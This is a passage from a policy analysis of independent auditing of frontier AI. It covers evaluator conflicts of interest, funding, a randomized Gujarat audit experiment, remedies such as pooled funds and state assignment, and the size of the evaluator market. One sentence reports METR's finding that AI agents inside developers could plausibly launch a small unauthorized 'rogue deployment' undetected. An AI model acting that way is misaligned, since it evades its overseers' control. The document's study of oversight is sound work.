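Chemistry and biology fall in between. A private evaluator can measure how much a model helps a novice with a harmless substitute for a dangerous procedure. But government experts may know where real attackers have failed, so they should probably judge the model's most worrying answers, even if they don't run every test. Stein and colleagues consider such tests critical, so they would want public bodies to be more closely involved.

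A private evaluator with deep access could draw out the model's best answers, and cleared officials could judge them. But finding a model's best answer usually takes many attempts, each building on the last. If the officials could say only that an answer was wrong, and not which step, the evaluator might give up on a model that needed only one hint to succeed.

Contractors with security clearance could do both jobs, and Hurel and colleagues include clearance-based access among their safeguards. They would still need the developer's permission, or a law, to see inside the model, and they could publish very little of what they found.

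## Who should choose and pay the evaluator

Even an evaluator with deep access and good security may write a mild report if the company it examines decides whether to hire it again. Illinois lets the developer make that decision, and so does California's scheme for IVOs, provided that the auditor's pay does not depend on its findings.

A fee that stays the same whatever the report says protects the auditor's income from the current contract but not from future ones. Suppose a developer pays an auditor $1 million a year and renews the contract 90% of the time after a mild report but only half the time after a harsh one. An auditor that always writes mild reports can expect nine more contracts, while one that writes a harsh report this year and mild ones afterward can expect five. The harsh report therefore costs the auditor $4 million in future fees on average.

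This can affect the result even if the auditor doesn't lie. Honest auditors could disagree about whether a weakness is serious, whether an odd test score deserves another week's work, and how hard to fight a redaction. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites psychological research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Such an auditor might write a mild report and sincerely believe it.

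### Pressure with and without a fee

Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them, according to CalMatters. METR charges developers nothing, so the pressure on it comes from needing a company's permission to see anything, rather than from fees.

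Evaluators have told Bauer-Kahan that they are careful about what they say because they want to keep their access and contracts, and in her interview with Jefferson Public Radio she asked what they leave out. Neither news report gives an example of a finding that an evaluator softened. METR said that concern about future invitations affected its drafting after the Hugging Face attack, but it stands by its conclusions. The evidence that this pressure exists is stronger than the evidence that it has changed any important result.

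Evaluators have set different rules to protect their independence. METR is funded mainly by donations from foundations, individuals and UK AISI, and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the EU AI Office. It has accepted no funding from AI companies and takes no donations from employees of frontier developers. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, had earlier described a looser rule in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, under which METR was open to gifts from some of these employees, though not from senior decision-makers, as long as the gifts made up less than half of its funding.

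METR does accept free use of developers' models, including the credits OpenAI supplied for the Hugging Face investigation. Barnes lists free access among METR's conflicting incentives, and says several companies also provide it for research unrelated to any particular evaluation. A developer that fell out with METR could therefore disrupt that research too. Refusing fees also has a drawback. Barnes says fundraising limits METR's hiring to some degree, while AI companies are offering rapidly rising pay.

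Apollo Research thinks developers should pay for evaluations. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally asks for a market-rate fee because it wants evaluation to develop like established industries. It refuses work if the payment depends on the result. It also refuses other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and staff with a financial interest in such an organisation take no part in the evaluation. Apollo Research has also received philanthropic funding, including a $2,178,700 grant recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research general support*. In January 2026, it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose that may also make a profit.

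Apollo's rules prevent the most blatant conflicts of interest, but it still has a reason to want the next contract. METR avoids that problem but still depends on developers for access and computing. Donations can also create bias, since donors motivated by fear of AI may prefer alarming findings. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk in its February report was very low, which is some evidence that donors do not dictate METR's conclusions.

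A developer can also control an evaluator without paying it. METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to report its findings outside the companies, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. If lawmakers changed only who pays evaluators, that kind of control would remain.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing who chooses and pays an auditor comes from a study by Duflo and colleagues of factories in Gujarat, in western India. Since 1996, the state has required its most polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant in the study normally hired a private firm, which was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the state regulator.

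The system had formal safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could remove those that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

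The researchers worked with the regulator for two years on a different system. They randomly placed 233 of 473 plants under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
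- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke. Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut that share by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come just from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

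The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. For organic waste in water discharged without further treatment, a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre. The average reading was 191 and the legal limit was 30, so a plant could make a large cut and still break the law. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose.

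Those plants had good reason to fear an honest report. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for the worst polluters, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off utilities to about a tenth of the plants. An honest AI audit would probably do less to change a developer's behaviour if officials ignored it or imposed only a trivial fine.

### Why no single change gets the credit

Every plant under the new rules got the whole package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. Auditors may have become honest only because a college might catch them, or because they could finally afford to take the measurements. Either explanation could fit the same overall results.

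Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately, and they expected some changes to fail on their own. If nobody repeated the measurements, a plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a good report. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in work even with some checks. If an assigned auditor's fee were too small, the auditor would not have the money to do the job.

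The separate evidence for the accuracy bonus is weaker. When the bonus began, the pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations compared with the other plants. But the bonus started at all of those plants at once, so the researchers had to assume that no other change at the time caused part of the rise.

A government that copied only the central fund therefore couldn't count on an 80% fall in false reports. The bonus would also be hard to copy for AI. A second laboratory can check the first by measuring smoke from the same chimney, but no instrument measures the probability that a model will help someone build a weapon. A second evaluator could still rerun a benchmark, or read a sample of transcripts to see whether they support the first evaluator's report.

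In response to the findings, Gujarat's regulator began changing its rules to make audits independent, according to the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), which helped fund the research.

### Shopping for a credit rating

Another problem is that a company allowed to compare several evaluators before picking one could choose the most lenient. Siegel-Singh warned in Jefferson Public Radio's report that AI auditing could repeat the mistakes of credit ratings. Until the 2008 financial crisis, a company selling bonds could in practice shop around for an agency willing to rate them favourably.

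Shopping for ratings can inflate them even if every agency is honest. Suppose each of three agencies has a 30% chance of wrongly judging a risky bond safe. If the agencies make their mistakes independently, and the seller can hear all three opinions and use the most favorable one, the seller will get a "safe" rating about 66% of the time.

The agencies' own interests seem to have made this worse. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Griffin and Tang of one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations (securities backed by bundles of debts). An internal team that monitored the securities judged them more accurately than the more business-minded team that rated them, and the gap between their assessments predicted later downgrades. Another 2011 study, by Strobl and Xia, compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that the companies paid and one that investors paid. The ratings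 differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business to lose.

An AI developer could shop in a similar way by letting three evaluators test an unreleased model under confidentiality agreements, then asking only the one with the most reassuring findings for a public report. A rule requiring developers to disclose every evaluation they commission would make this harder.

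Reforms to credit ratings mostly still let the seller choose the agency. In 2008, New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the agencies that required sellers to pay up front, so an agency could earn something even if the seller then preferred a rival. Later laws restricted the other services that agencies could sell to companies they rated. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives.

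### Five remedies

The remedies people propose for AI differ in how much they take out of the developer's hands.

| Remedy | Who chooses the evaluator? | Who gains power? | Who supports it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing conflicts of interest | Developer | Readers of the report | METR, the signatories of the researchers' letter, Stein and colleagues |
| Rotation | Developer, but it must change evaluators | Newer evaluators | Leicht, among others |
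| Pooled fund | Developer or the fund | The fund's managers | Siegel-Singh, Anthropic |
| Assignment by the state | Public officials | Public officials | Stein and colleagues, for critical audits. California's experts suggest considering it |
| Levy on audit fees | Developer | Officials who spend the money | California's experts, to fund public computing |

Disclosure would take little effort and could begin at once. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for regulation goes beyond listing funders, according to the analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. It would have evaluators publish a review stating whether they disagreed with any of the developer's main claims and whether its redactions were appropriate. That would help readers judge a particular risk report more than a list of funders would. Readers cannot tell from a list how much to discount a report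 by an evaluator that received, say, $400,000 in credits, or what the evaluator decided to leave out.

Rotation reduces the future income at stake. In the example at the start of this section, an auditor with a three-year limit would have at most two more contracts to lose in its first year and none in its third. But Gujarat already had a three-year limit when auditors were falsely clearing 29% of readings. A company that must change auditors can still pick another lenient one. The outgoing auditor may also hope to work for one of the few other frontier developers, which could have read its last report. Each change also takes time, because the new team has to learn the company's systems, and it gives more people access to its secrets. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission argued for compulsory rotation of financial auditors around 2002, but that year's reform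 law did not include it.

A pooled fund would pay evaluators so that the companies they examine don't pay them directly. Siegel-Singh wants companies and governments to contribute to such a fund, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. Stein and colleagues also recommend a mix of public money and industry fees. The fund could buy computing power too, so that evaluators would not need credits from the developer they were investigating. But it would not give evaluators a right of access, and METR's experience suggests that even an evaluator that charges no fees feels pressure to stay on good terms with developers.

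The fund's managers would need protection from its contributors. If six developers paid equal shares and one withdrew after a harsh report, the fund would lose a sixth of its industry money. Compulsory contributions would prevent that, although large contributors might still expect seats on the board. The central fund in Gujarat doesn't show how to handle this, because the researchers raised its money themselves. Developers might also still choose their own evaluators. Anthropic's June proposal seems to allow this, since it would require developers to engage an evaluator with no financial interest in them. If the fund paid whichever evaluator a developer picked, evaluators could still win work by being known as lenient.

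California's proposed surcharge on audit fees would do little for independence, since the developer would still choose and pay the auditor and the extra money would go to CalCompute. The surcharge would also make a thorough audit more expensive relative to a quick one, which a levy on revenue or on the computing used for training would not do. CalMatters notes that Becerra, the governor-elect, supported funding CalCompute during his campaign.

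The money could do more good if it paid for checks on the auditors. If repeating the main parts of an audit costs half as much as the original, a 10% surcharge would pay to re-examine one audit in five. The colleges in Gujarat repeated the same share of readings.

### Assignment by the state

Having a public body assign evaluators would reduce developers' influence the most. An evaluator has much less reason to please a developer if its next job will come from a public body, whatever the developer thinks of its last report. Stein and colleagues suggest that a public body appoint audit firms from a pool according to their expertise. Europe already has a similar arrangement, a panel of independent experts to which it appointed 60 people in June 2026, according to The Next Web.

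The public body would also have to control the fee. Duflo and colleagues point out that an assigned auditor could otherwise charge a company as much as the company would pay to avoid a bad report, because the company could not choose another auditor. A flat fee suits routine pollution readings, but AI audits vary from a few weeks' work for one person to a month's work for dozens. Officials would have to agree on the scope of each audit and know enough to judge whether the price was reasonable.

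Developers can fairly say that they often know better than an official which evaluator has the right skills and can keep a secret. They can also hire one quickly, which matters after an incident. OpenAI, for example, had investigators on site within weeks of the Hugging Face attack. A law could let developers commission extra evaluations and object to an assigned evaluator for a specific reason, such as its work for a rival, but not choose the replacement.

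The more serious objection is that state assignment brings back the political control that outside evaluators were meant to avoid. An official could send a sympathetic auditor to a favoured company and a hostile one to a company that had criticised the government. White House officials forced out Collin Burns, reportedly over his ties to Anthropic, and could for the same reason drop an evaluator that employed former Anthropic staff. Even if officials never interfered this way, evaluators that relied on the state for work would feel soft pressure to keep them happy, much as they now feel pressure to please developers.

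This is a strong objection to letting an official choose freely, but a lottery would address much of it. In Gujarat, the researchers assigned plants to auditors at random, giving more plants to auditors with more staff, so nobody could assign a friend a lenient auditor. A private evaluator can also be harder to silence than a government office if it has a legal right to publish and other sources of income. METR, for example, has a contract with the EU AI Office and support from a British public body and many private donors, so it could probably survive losing any one government's money.

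But a lottery needs enough qualified entrants. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year of the experiment, and more of them wanted to take part than the researchers needed. Frontier AI has far fewer evaluators, and they are not interchangeable. SecureBio, for example, could not simply take over a hacking test from Irregular. If only two organisations could test a model's knowledge of biological weapons, an official who refused to license one would in effect have chosen the other. A law could make it harder for officials to choose the evaluator this way by requiring them to publish their reasons for refusing or revoking a licence, and by letting the affected evaluator appeal to a court.

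## How each choice changes the market for outside evaluators

In 2026, few organisations can examine a frontier model in depth, and government policy will help decide whether that changes. A law requiring developers to hire auditors would bring evaluators paying customers. A public office that does the same tests for free could take away evaluators' work, staff or access to models, which economists call crowding out. But public testing can also help private evaluators grow through contracts, shared methods and trained people. So far there is more evidence that public testing helps private evaluators than that it crowds them out, though this evidence comes from a period when most government testing was small and voluntary.

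### A small market that depends heavily on grants

Nobody can say exactly how many capable evaluators there are, because there is no licence or public register. The AI Evaluator Forum's twelve member organisations give a rough idea, but they are not interchangeable, since a specialist in biology cannot replace one in hacking. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* examines 75 system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model and the tests behind its release. Of the 519 evaluations it mapped, 68% were the developers' own. Outsiders did the rest, about 166 or roughly two per card, and the same outside evaluators recur from one developer to the next. The count is a poor measure of effort, since a quick benchmark and a month-long investigation may each appear as one evaluation.

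METR, a nonprofit evaluator, took in $13.6 million and spent $8.2 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, which draws on METR's tax filing. METR now lists 25 technical staff. If the six people it has sent to Anthropic all come from that group, one developer occupies about a quarter of them. Staffing four companies at that level would then take 24 of the 25, leaving almost no one for METR's other work.

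These organisations can depend heavily on a few large gifts, so donors can change their size quickly. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that builds benchmarks and studies trends in AI, received $22.7 million in October 2026 from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. That grant exceeds METR's whole income for 2024. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an unsigned newsletter, reports that Redwood Research's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, a year in which it spent $2.9 million. Nonprofits sometimes record all of a multi-year grant as income in the first year, so the fall may not mean that donors lost interest.

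The newsletter also estimates that Coefficient Giving and its main funder have supplied 30 to 40% of all tracked money for AI safety research. That estimate is doubtful because the newsletter gives $336 million as the total for both AI safety and all causes. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* has better evidence of concentrated funding. It finds that money for evaluators is significantly more concentrated than chance would produce.

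Private investors have recently started funding evaluators too. Irregular (2025) raised $80 million in September 2025, in a round led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures, and said it already had "millions" in annual revenue. Its customers include OpenAI and Anthropic, and SecurityWeek's *Irregular Raises $80 Million for AI Security Testing Lab* also lists Google. When Apollo Research (2026) became a public benefit corporation, it said demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and would be hard to meet as a nonprofit. It also raised an undisclosed amount from investors, mainly to build tools that monitor AI coding agents.

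The overall split between grants and fees is unknown. Private companies don't have to publish their accounts, so outsiders can't tell how much of Irregular's revenue comes from testing frontier models or what it charges for a test.

### Does free government testing take customers away?

A developer that mainly wants to assure customers that its model has been independently examined might take CAISSI's free test and cancel a paid one. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues describe a related problem in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*. They say that government institutes that write all their own tests do not encourage the emerging private organisations that could write them. This is the researchers' judgement rather than a measured effect, and some of them work for Apollo Research and SecureBio, which have both done paid work for governments.

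There is little sign that developers have cancelled work with private evaluators because of government testing. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to American government tests in August 2024. Irregular named both as partners in September 2025, and Apollo was still reporting growing demand in January 2026. The AI industry was expanding at the time, so demand for private evaluators might have grown even faster without the government tests. Compulsory government tests might also reduce demand more than voluntary ones, because developers could come to see private tests as duplicates.

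Governments have also hired private evaluators. UK AISI, for example, contracted Apollo Research to develop tests for deception. A well-funded public tester can therefore bring private evaluators more work.

The European Union has bought outside help on a larger scale. In May 2025 it opened a tender for technical assistance to its AI Office, which MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) valued at €9 million. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety* divides the work into six lots. Five cover particular risks: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of control, harmful manipulation and risks to society. The sixth covers software for running tests on agents. Contractors for the five risk lots organise workshops on how harm could happen, build new tests, adapt existing ones and try to provoke dangerous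 behaviour when the Commission asks.

FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, leads the group that won the weapons lot. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) names five other organisations in the group, including SecureBio and the evaluation company EquiStamp, and says the work will last three years. SecureBio will adapt its existing virology test, write new ones and compare models' scores with those of human experts. Technopolis Group, a consultancy, is working on the lot for risks to society, according to its announcement *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026). Public contracts have therefore drawn in organisations beyond the few that developers usually hire.

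The sums are modest, however. If the six lots were equal, each would be worth €1.5 million, or €500,000 a year for three years. Six organisations sharing one lot equally would each get about €83,000 a year, which might not pay for one full-time specialist. A contract of this size can give an evaluator experience and a respected customer, but not enough income to stay in business.

Scale AI may not have earned any money from its agreement with CAISSI. The two have worked together since February 2025 under a cooperative research and development agreement, to which American law lets an agency contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but not funds for its partner. Scale asked which national security subject to begin with, and the government chose chemistry, according to FedScoop. Experts then wrote the 600 questions of the DualChem benchmark, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked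 them. Scale published the results after CAISSI's renaming in late September 2026, so the partners took at least 19 months to produce their first benchmark.

Scale also learned from this which risks officials care about and gained a public example of its work to show other customers. Max Fenkell, its head of government relations, told FedScoop that the company could "easily go build this over and over again" in other fields. Scale AI's *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) proposes making this division of labour standard, with officials choosing the risks and interpreting the results while outside evaluators build and run the tests. Scale would profit from that arrangement. It would also have trouble acting as an independent auditor of every developer, since Meta bought a 49% stake in it in 2025.

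DualChem shows that a government office and a private firm can build a test together. SecureBio's earlier contract from CAISI is better evidence that the US government will pay for such work, although SecureBio (2026) does not report how much it received.

### What six customers could pay

A simple calculation shows how much each policy might be worth to private evaluators:

Yearly private income = developers covered × audits per developer × price per audit × share done privately

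"Audit" here includes evaluations of models. The inputs below are assumptions, some of them with a basis in recent cases:

- **Price:** $1 million. Apollo Research announced a pilot at OpenAI in November 2026 in which six evaluators work for four months, or 24 person-months in all. At an assumed $25,000 a month each, that costs $600,000. Computing adds $400,000, METR's estimate for its Hugging Face investigation.
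- **Developers:** six under a legal duty, the number Stein and colleagues assumed, and four under voluntary access. METR studied internal models at four companies in early 2026.
- **Audits:** two a year for each developer under voluntary access. A legal duty is assumed to mean three, one of the company's safety practices and two of new models.
- **Private share:** 40% where government testers use contractors.

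| Policy | Developers | Audits per developer | Price | Private share | Private income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary access | 4 | 2 | $1 million | 100% | $8 million |
| Mandated outside audits | 6 | 3 | $1 million | 100% | $18 million |
| Government testing only | 6 | 3 | $1 million | 0% | $0 |
| Government testing with contractors | 6 | 3 | $1 million | 40% | $7.2 million |

The voluntary figure probably overstates fees, since METR would do its share of the work for nothing. Even so, private evaluators earn almost as much when government does most of the testing as they do under voluntary access. The law raises the number of audits from 8 to 18, so a 40% share gives them about 7. They would break even with voluntary access if the government gave them about 44% of the audits. With a smaller share, they would have less work than under voluntary access.

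A government that wanted 18 audits of this depth would have to spend $18 million a year, whether it used its own staff or contractors. CAISSI's whole budget is about $10 million, so at its present size it could not replace even a private market this small.

A narrow mandate might not enlarge the market either. Illinois requires one audit a year, which would bring in $6 million from six developers. If the four companies in the voluntary example kept their existing evaluations, total income would rise from $8 million to $14 million. If they decided the compulsory audit was enough and dropped the rest, it would fall to $6 million.

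The price is the least certain assumption. Find a Tender, the British procurement site, lists a contract of about £64,000 for an outside review of UK AISI's methods for assessing risk. That is a different and smaller job, but an auditor who only read documents might charge a similar amount. Six Illinois audits at that price would bring in about £384,000 a year, too little to support one organisation of METR's size. If developers had to buy continuous testing, the total could be many times larger. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, argues for testing during training because a misaligned model could already do harm at that stage, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

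Irregular has raised $80 million, more than all the audits in the mandated example would bring in over four years. Its investors presumably expect it to sell security to many customers beyond the six developers. Apollo's monitoring tools also have a wider market. Such products could give an evaluator income between audits, but they may create conflicts of interest if it sells them to the developers it examines.

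Evaluators have so few customers that losing one matters a great deal. Under mandated audits, each developer accounts for $3 million, a sixth of the market. An evaluator that works for two developers would lose half its income if one left, and might have to dismiss specialists it could not easily replace. A mandate keeps total demand steady, because the departing developer must hire another evaluator, but it does not replace the first evaluator's lost income.

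Government contracts remove the need to please developers but can make losing a customer more damaging. In the last row of the table, one public office pays the whole $7.2 million. If its budget were cut or a new director preferred government staff, private evaluators could lose all of that income at once. SecureBio has some protection because it has worked for both the American government and the European Commission.

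### Access and skilled people

Evaluators also need time with the models, and government testing could reduce it. Some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks before a release. Many share a single connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage limit. If a government asks to test the same model in the same weeks, the developer may find it easiest to turn away the private evaluator, whom it has less reason to fear. An evaluator that had to wait for the government's review under Executive Order 14409, which can last 30 days, might have little time left.

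Government could instead help outside evaluators get access to models. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that a public institute negotiate access for them, which would spare a small nonprofit from bargaining alone with a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The institute would also learn what the contracts allowed. Mandated access would go further, since the developer could not refuse.

Voluntary government testing has not prevented private evaluators from getting deep access to models. For a study published in May, METR used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", running without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation. METR says the access let it put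 an upper bound on the risk without the caveats its earlier work had needed. Most outside evaluators, however, have not had access to developers' live internal systems, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026).

Competition for staff is a stronger reason to expect government testing to crowd out outside evaluators. METR needs people who understand frontier research well enough to challenge a developer's arguments, and Barnes says it competes directly with AI companies to hire them. For now those companies are a much bigger rival than CAISI, which could not afford many such people. But a government that did all the testing itself might need 75 staff, even on the low estimate given earlier. That is three times METR's technical staff, and the government would have to recruit many of the 75 from evaluators or developers.

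Over a longer period, a public office can also add to the supply of evaluators. It can hire a biologist or a network security specialist, teach them how to test models and lose them a few years later to a private evaluator. Stein and colleagues recommend that government institutes run training and partner programmes for this reason. But the office takes experienced people from the market before it returns newly trained ones. Contracts avoid some of this early loss, because specialists stay with their employers while they work on the government's tests.

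### Shared methods and reputation

Testing software is expensive to build, so a government that gives it away makes it easier for new evaluators to start. UK AISI did this with Inspect, a tool for writing and running evaluations. Evaluators can use it to give a model a task, record what it does and score the result without building their own system. Free public software could undercut companies that sell similar tools, but none of the evaluators described here seems to depend on such sales. Private groups share their methods too. METR has released Hawk, its platform for running very large numbers of tests, and at least one government unit uses it.

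Some tests have costs that software cannot remove. Chris Canal, the head of EquiStamp, told Axios that someone had asked his company to build a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, in which models must find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. To do this responsibly, he would have to buy details of real flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against governments such as North Korea's. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million, up to a fifth of CAISSI's budget. A public body could pay for such a benchmark once and let several cleared evaluators use it.

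But a government might not share what it pays for. The European tender asks for new tests that are "private to the Commission". Secrecy stops developers from training models on the questions, and Scale withholds DualChem's questions for the same reason. Secrecy also means that competitors learn little from the work, while the contractors gain experience. The Commission could keep the questions secret but publish how contractors designed and checked them.

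A government's approval can also help an evaluator find other customers. SecureBio announced its European contract as its second major government contract, which is useful to mention to developers or donors. Formal accreditation would let newcomers prove themselves without years of contacts inside AI companies. But if the government tested every model itself, developers might value its verdict so much more than private ones that they stopped paying for private evaluations.

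The risk of being sued can also keep evaluators out of the market. Thurnherr and colleagues warn that a small evaluator unsure of its liability may feel pressure to accept an exploitative contract. They suggest several measures that might help over two to four years, including having a public institute take on some of that liability at first. The public would then bear some of the cost of an evaluator's mistakes, so the institute would need to check the quality of the evaluator's work.

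### Three older markets

A government that requires certification before assessors are ready may end up narrowing the requirement, as the US Defense Department did with CMMC, its cybersecurity programme for contractors. The first CMMC rule took effect in November 2020, before any assessment firm was fully authorised, and that version of the programme would have required outside certification of almost every contractor. In 2021 the department redesigned the programme and let companies with less sensitive information assess themselves.

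The department estimated in its 2024 rule that about 76,600 companies would still need outside certification, yet fewer than 100 firms were authorised to provide it when the new requirements began to enter contracts in November 2025. Certificates last three years, so even 100 firms would each have to assess 766 companies every three years, or about 255 a year, which is roughly one every working day. The department therefore phased in the requirement over several years.

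Frontier AI would not have this problem of volume, because six developers need only a few audits each. The problem of qualifying the assessors is more relevant to AI. Before a private firm can certify defence contractors, government specialists must assess the firm's own cybersecurity. These specialists helped create the private market, but a shortage of them could also hold it back. An AI programme that licensed evaluators with access to developers' secrets would also need public experts to assess the evaluators' cybersecurity.

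Under a 1997 law, makers of many low-risk and moderate-risk medical devices can pay an accredited private reviewer to examine an application instead of having the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review it first. The reviewer sends a recommendation to the FDA, which has 30 days to decide. Makers that use a private reviewer avoid the FDA's own fee, but only a small minority of the roughly 3,000 devices the agency clears each year have taken this route.

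One likely reason is that the FDA sometimes repeated the private reviewer's work, which left the maker with little to gain from paying for it. In an agreement with industry that took effect in 2017, the agency promised to work towards ending its routine repetition of these reviews. An AI developer could also have little to gain from paying a private evaluator if it had to send the report to CAISI and CAISI then ran all the tests again. Private evaluators would have more to offer if CAISI relied on their unclassified tests and checked only a sample.

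Over decades, a legal requirement for outside checks can create a large and lasting market, but a few firms may come to dominate it, as happened in company auditing. American securities laws of 1933 and 1934 helped make outside audits compulsory for companies that sell shares to the public, and a large profession grew to meet the permanent demand. Mergers and the collapse of Arthur Andersen in 2002 reduced the eight big international firms of the 1980s to four. In 2008, the Government Accountability Office reported that those four audited 98% of American public companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue.

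If more than a thousand large customers ended up with four firms, six AI developers might end up with one or two. Independence rules would narrow the choice further. Suppose three firms can audit frontier developers, but one has helped a developer write its safety framework and another sells that developer monitoring tools. Only the third could credibly audit the developer, which would have nobody to switch to. A government that wanted several evaluators to survive might have to divide the work among them, as the European Commission partly did by splitting its tender into lots.

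### Who will be qualified in Illinois?

Illinois's first audits are due from January 2028, so evaluators have about a year to prepare. In The Korea Times, James and Chase Malackowski, who run an AI assurance company, argue that the law requires audits from a profession that doesn't exist. Under the law, auditors must have technical experience and follow generally accepted auditing standards. The large accounting firms know how to check a company against a written standard but would need to add technical expertise. Specialist evaluators have that expertise, but they mostly test models and do not sign formal opinions on whether a company has complied with a law.

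The Malackowskis add that many evaluators have research relationships with developers, which they say the law forbids. But the law forbids only financial interests, so a research partnership that involves no money may be acceptable. The Malackowskis' company would benefit from the new profession they recommend.

Accounting firms could solve part of this by signing the report and hiring evaluators as specialists for the difficult parts. In the example of the fifty biology questions, the accountants would check that the developer asked the model the questions and acted on the score, and the specialists would judge whether the developer's public claims about the result were misleading. But the accounting firm would probably control the contract, and if it bid low to win the work, it might pay for only a few days of the specialists' time.

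There are probably enough evaluators to meet the Illinois duty alone. If each audit took 24 person-months, as in the worked example, six audits would need 12 people working full-time for a year. Audits that mostly reviewed documents would need far fewer. Three audits per developer would need 36 people, more than METR's technical staff, so adding a federal or Californian mandate to the Illinois one could create a shortage.

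California may have partly decided who is qualified before the Illinois duty begins, because Newsom's order sets earlier deadlines for the state's IVO criteria and its register of auditors. A developer in Illinois could choose an auditor that meets California's criteria, though Illinois law doesn't require this. Illinois could also pay for trial audits during 2027, which would show how long the work takes and give a few teams experience before their reports have legal consequences.
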